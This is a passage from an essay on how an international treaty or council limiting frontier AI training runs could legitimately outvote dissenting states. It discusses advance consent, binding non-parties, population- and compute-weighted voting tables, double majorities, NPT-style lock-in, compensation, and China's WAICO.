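A government that refuses a limit in the name of consent may be exposing others to a danger they never accepted. If a training run in Texas or Shanghai produced a system that nobody could control, people in Ghana would suffer the consequences without having had any say. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* argues that governments may be unable to protect even their own citizens from such risks unless they cooperate. Paternalism means forcing someone to act for their own good, so the charge does not apply, as Pavel notes, to rules that stop a state from harming others.

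This argument depends on the size of the danger, which nobody knows. If a run has a 1% chance of killing everyone, a country of 10 million people faces 100,000 expected deaths and has an overwhelming complaint. If the chance is one in a million, the expected number is 10, which is closer to the risks that countries accept from their neighbours' aircraft and chemical plants. Informed people's estimates differ by at least this much. The model might also help people abroad, for example by speeding up the search for new drugs, so a majority that forbids the run is deciding for others who might benefit.

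This uncertainty is a poor reason to leave the decision to the state that wants to train. That state would be judging its own case, since it would receive the profits while most of the possible victims would be abroad. The other governments are not neutral either. Those with no AI industry lose little by believing in the danger, and those whose companies are behind have a commercial reason to claim they do. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which has 40 members and no more than two from any country, could provide an estimate of the danger that neither side controls. A majority would have a better claim to overrule a dissenter if it acted on such an estimate rather than on its own fears.

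### Consent given in advance

An outvoted party seems to have less to complain about, because it accepted the voting procedure when it ratified the treaty. The international lawyer Christian Tomuschat, who lectured in 1993 on obligations that arise for states without or against their will, objected that such advance consent is a legal fiction, something lawyers treat as true for convenience.

A government that accepts a ban on training above 10²⁶ FLOP may not foresee a council lowering the threshold to 10²² twenty years later, under a different government and for reasons nobody yet understands. Because the state agreed to the procedure, it is treated in law as having agreed to the result.

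Still, people often commit themselves to results they cannot foresee. A company that accepts arbitration has to pay if the arbitrator rules against it, and few would call its consent fictional. The strength of such consent depends largely on how wide the range of possible results was. Advance consent is close to the ordinary kind when the parties ratify a formula for lowering the threshold as training methods improve. It is much weaker when they let a council set any threshold it considers necessary, because they have put no limit on what they could be bound to.

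Continued membership is weak evidence that a country consents to an agreement if withdrawing would cut off its supply of chips. Some would say that a party renews its consent each year by staying, but David Hume dismissed a similar argument about citizens in 1748. He wrote that a poor labourer who stays in his country does not thereby consent to its government, any more than a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. The country has more choice than the man on the ship. But if it joined only because a coalition threatened to cut off its chips, even its ratification is doubtful evidence of free consent.

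Defenders of majority rule could stop relying on consent. As Besson observes, legal theorists no longer treat consent as the source of the law's authority inside a country. Residents have to pay taxes they voted against, under constitutions written before they were born. An outvoted state might likewise have a duty to obey because the procedure was fair and the results were good. Ginsburg (2014), in *From Contract to Status*, describes international law as already moving from consent towards legitimacy based on results. But he also sees a return to status and power, and a powerful state can always claim that its own rule produces good results.

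### A state that never agreed to the vote

Advance consent, whether real or fictional, cannot justify binding a non-party, because a non-party never ratified the clause that lets the others vote. The nearest substitute is the promise UN members make in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Most members made that promise decades before frontier AI training existed, so it is a very weak form of consent to a compute threshold.

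Perhaps a non-party owes restraint because other states' restraint makes it safer. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart suggested in 1955 that people who benefit when others follow shared rules should do their part too. Robert Nozick replied in 1974 with the example of a neighbourhood that sets up a public-address system, which each resident runs for one day a year to entertain the rest. Nozick thought that a man who had enjoyed the broadcasts, but never agreed to the scheme, did not have to give up his day. A non-party could likewise argue that it owes no restraint in return for safety it never asked for.

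A non-party that endangers other countries cannot rely on Nozick's reply, because the duty not to endanger others does not depend on joining a scheme. The case for binding non-parties therefore has to rest on the danger they create, and it is only as strong as the evidence of that danger. It also supports a narrower duty than membership would, so a non-party with equally strict safeguards of its own could fairly refuse orders from a council it had never joined.

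### A majority of what?

Diplomats usually count states, and two thirds of the UN's members is 129. The table adds up the members' populations, starting with the smallest, using rounded UN estimates for 2024.

| Population of member | States | People (millions) | States so far | Share of world population so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 million | 37 | 12 | 37 | 0.1% |
| 1–5 million | 32 | 82 | 69 | 1.2% |
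| 5–10 million | 30 | 205 | 99 | 3.7% |
| 10–20 million | 30 | 411 | 129 | 8.7% |
| Over 20 million | 64 | 7,400 | 193 | Nearly 100% |

The 129 smallest UN members could form a two-thirds majority while representing less than 9% of the world's people. This is an extreme case, since they include Switzerland, Cuba, Singapore and Somalia, which have little reason to vote as a bloc. Any 65 members can also block a two-thirds majority, and the 65 smallest contain only about 1% of the world's people.

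Votes could instead be weighted by population, economic output or AI computing capacity. The next table gives approximate shares under each rule, using 2024 output at market prices and the Paris Peace Forum's figures for computing capacity.

| | One vote per state | Population | Economic output | AI computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5% | 4% | 26% | 75% |
| China | 0.5% | 17% | 17% | 15% |
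| European Union (27 states) | 14% | 6% | 18% | 5% |
| Everyone else | 85% | 73% | 39% | 5% |

Weighting votes by population treats people most equally in principle, but governments would cast the votes, and China's government would cast 17% of them whatever its citizens thought. Together with India, which has about 18%, it could block any decision that required a two-thirds majority. If votes were weighted by economic output, the United States and China could block such a decision together, but neither could do so alone.

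If votes were allocated by computing capacity, the United States could pass or block anything alone. The state that most needed restraining would control the decision, and governments could gain votes by building more data centres. Votes based on contributions make sense in a bank, where members risk the money they put in, but frontier training also puts people at risk in countries that have no AI chips.

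Weighted votes are less common than equal ones. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey, reports that in the decades after the Second World War about 45% of international organisations used majority voting with equal votes, 35% required unanimity and 20% weighted their votes. Weighting makes powerful states more willing to join but leaves weaker members easier to exploit.

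### Double majorities as a compromise

A double majority, like the one in the Montreal Protocol, requires a proposal to win under two different ways of counting the vote. EU governments can pass most laws if 55% of member states agree and those states contain 65% of the EU's people. The first condition protects small countries and the second protects large ones.

If the UN's members voted under the EU rule, passing a proposal would take 107 states with about 5.3 billion people. The 129 smallest members would have too few people to pass one alone, and the 20 largest would be too few states, even though about 70% of the world's people live in them. China and India together would have just enough people to block any proposal. EU law prevents two states from doing this by requiring at least four to block a proposal, and a world body could copy that clause.

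A training treaty might use computing capacity as the second count, but that would give the United States a veto. Drafters could weaken that veto by capping each state's share at 20 points. The United States would then have 20 points, China 15, the EU's members 5 and everyone else 5, and a majority of the 45 points would be 23. The others could outvote the United States only if China and nearly all the rest agreed, while the United States would need only a few allies to outvote China. Both countries would keep a great deal of influence, but neither would have an absolute veto.

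The United States has accepted only a milder arrangement of this kind. Under the early rules of Intelsat, a satellite communications organisation that began in 1964, it could block major decisions but could not make them alone. According to Forethought, such decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, or another 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock.

### Standards for a council that limits training

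The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed standards for legitimate global institutions in 2006. They considered an institution legitimate if it has a right to rule, even if it is not perfectly just. States then have reason to respect even decisions they dislike. Buchanan and Keohane rejected state consent as a sufficient test because many governments do not represent their people and weak states often have no practical way to refuse. They also thought global democracy was out of reach for the time being. They instead combined several standards, which the table applies to a council with power over training.

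| Standard | Question for the council |
|---|---|
| Minimal moral acceptability | Does it avoid serious human rights abuses, including when it enforces the limit? |
| Comparative benefit | Does it achieve more than feasible alternatives, such as a pact among willing states? |
| Institutional integrity | Does it keep to its own procedures and stated goals? |
| Continuing consent of democracies | Do democratic states go on supporting it? |
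| Openness to scrutiny | Can outsiders find out what it does, and challenge the terms on which it is accountable? |

Comparative benefit would be hard to show without the main AI powers, because their absence could make everyone else's restraint nearly useless. Both of MIRI's drafts also have problems with integrity. In one, the council could raise the threshold high enough to eliminate the ban, and in the other, the United States and China could each refuse inspections of their own data centres.

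Under the standard on democracies, an American refusal would count against the council but a Chinese refusal would not. It is less clear how much one democracy's objection should weigh when many others agree. The US–China draft would need the lasting support of democracies such as France and Japan, which would have no vote on the council.

Any body that handles dangerous technology has difficulty being open, because others may learn how to use a training method from the evidence that it is dangerous. The council could still publish its votes, its reasons and its experts' estimates, and let vetted outside scientists examine the rest.

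### Locked out by an equal rule

A training limit adopted by a fair vote could still have unfair effects. The usual comparison is with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises as nuclear powers the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 and requires all other parties to forgo nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and the others kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology. More than half a century later, the five together still have over 11,000 warheads. Politicians in India, which never joined the treaty, have called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

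A compute threshold could apply equally to every state and still preserve the lead of companies that had already trained models above it. If governments banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but left existing models in use, American and Chinese companies could keep selling theirs, while a Nigerian company could never train an equivalent. Beijing already describes American controls on chips and model weights as an attempt to maintain technological hegemony, according to China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026). Chesterman (2025) argues in *Silicon Sovereigns* that debates about AI pay too little attention to who gains, who loses and who decides, and that a few companies now rival states in influence.

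This complaint does not give latecomers a right to train dangerous systems. If the next training run might kill everyone, the fact that an earlier one was lawful does not make it safer. But the countries that profit from the freeze owe something to those that bear its burden.

### Shared access, payment, seats, deadlines and courts

The most direct remedy is to share the technology that the limit still allows. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) proposes a technology transfer fund with contributions from advanced states, and a jointly run pool of computing power. For a training treaty, sharing access to finished models would be safer than sharing access to large clusters, but it would leave users dependent on a supplier that could cut them off in a dispute. A joint facility would reduce that dependence, but if it were large, the parties would have to guard it closely because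 it could also be used for a forbidden training run.

Compensation can sometimes turn a disputed rule into one that everybody accepts. If the nine winners in the earlier example pay the tenth state 6 between them, all ten are better off and nobody has to overrule anyone. It is hard to decide who deserves payment, though. Paying a poor country for opportunities it gives up resembles the fund that helped developing countries comply with the Montreal Protocol, but paying a superpower to stop endangering others looks more like ransom. It could also tempt other governments to start a programme in order to be paid to end it.

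Seats on the council, such as the ten elected ones in MIRI's first draft, would give excluded states a say. Those states would also need money for technical staff, since a delegate who cannot assess the evidence will probably follow an ally. A seat does not always persuade a powerful state to join. When governments revised the rules for deep-sea mining in 1994, they guaranteed the United States a seat on the seabed authority's council, but the United States still has not joined.

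A time limit would make the rule lapse unless the required majority renewed it, so those who wanted to keep binding the others would have to persuade them again. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally required a majority of its parties to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent without a vote, in exchange for further promises on disarmament, and the states without nuclear weapons gave up much of their leverage. An AI treaty could avoid that mistake by requiring its benefits and voting shares to be renewed every five years. The limit on training should probably stay in force during the negotiations, since a deadlock would otherwise legalise the training that the parties feared.

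An independent court could check that the council stayed within its powers. Judges are poorly placed to decide whether 10²⁴ FLOP is the right figure, but they can decide whether the council followed the procedure, used the agreed formula and treated states alike. Similarly, the law of the sea convention lets its seabed chamber hear complaints that the authority broke the rules or misused its powers, but the chamber cannot substitute its own discretion for the authority's. Major powers might resist even this limited review. Pavel lists China and Russia among the states that rejected a compulsory role for the ICJ in certain disputes under the Vienna Convention.

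### What China and the Global South ask for

Chinese proposals emphasize giving states a voice in AI governance. In July 2025, the Chinese government proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. That November, China submitted its Global AI Governance Initiative to a UN commission on science and technology (China 2025). In it, China calls for states to build consensus through dialogue and for developing countries to have more representation in AI governance.

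Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes its approach as "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". According to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, the organisation had 38 founding members by November, and China was the first of them to approve the agreement.

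As Magliveras (2026) explains, WAICO's council must first try to reach consensus, but if every effort fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide. A quorum is two thirds of the membership, so if all 38 founders ratify, 26 could meet and 18 of them could carry a decision. China would have no veto, although it has more than two fifths of the members' combined population.

China therefore does not object in principle to a body on AI that can outvote it. But WAICO has no power to limit model training. Its functions include sharing technology, training officials and coordinating standards, and it covers only civilian AI. China risks little in votes on these matters, and members that want its help have a reason not to oppose it. President Xi Jinping has promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes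 AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) leaves open whether members will have a real choice of standards or adopt China's.

In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), the researcher Veronika Blablová observes that WAICO treats AI safety and governance as a matter of distributing capabilities to states that lack them. Capping capabilities is a very different aim. Mia Mottley's principle that every country should be able to build AI on its own terms also favors spreading capabilities. Völkerrechtsblog comes closer to combining the two aims, with binding safety standards for high-risk AI alongside the transfer fund and equal votes for Global South states.

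Under one vote per state, countries outside the United States, China and the EU would cast 85% of the votes on a training limit. Most of them are asking for more AI, so supporters of a limit could not assume majority support. They would probably have to offer access to existing models and a lasting say over the threshold to win a majority.
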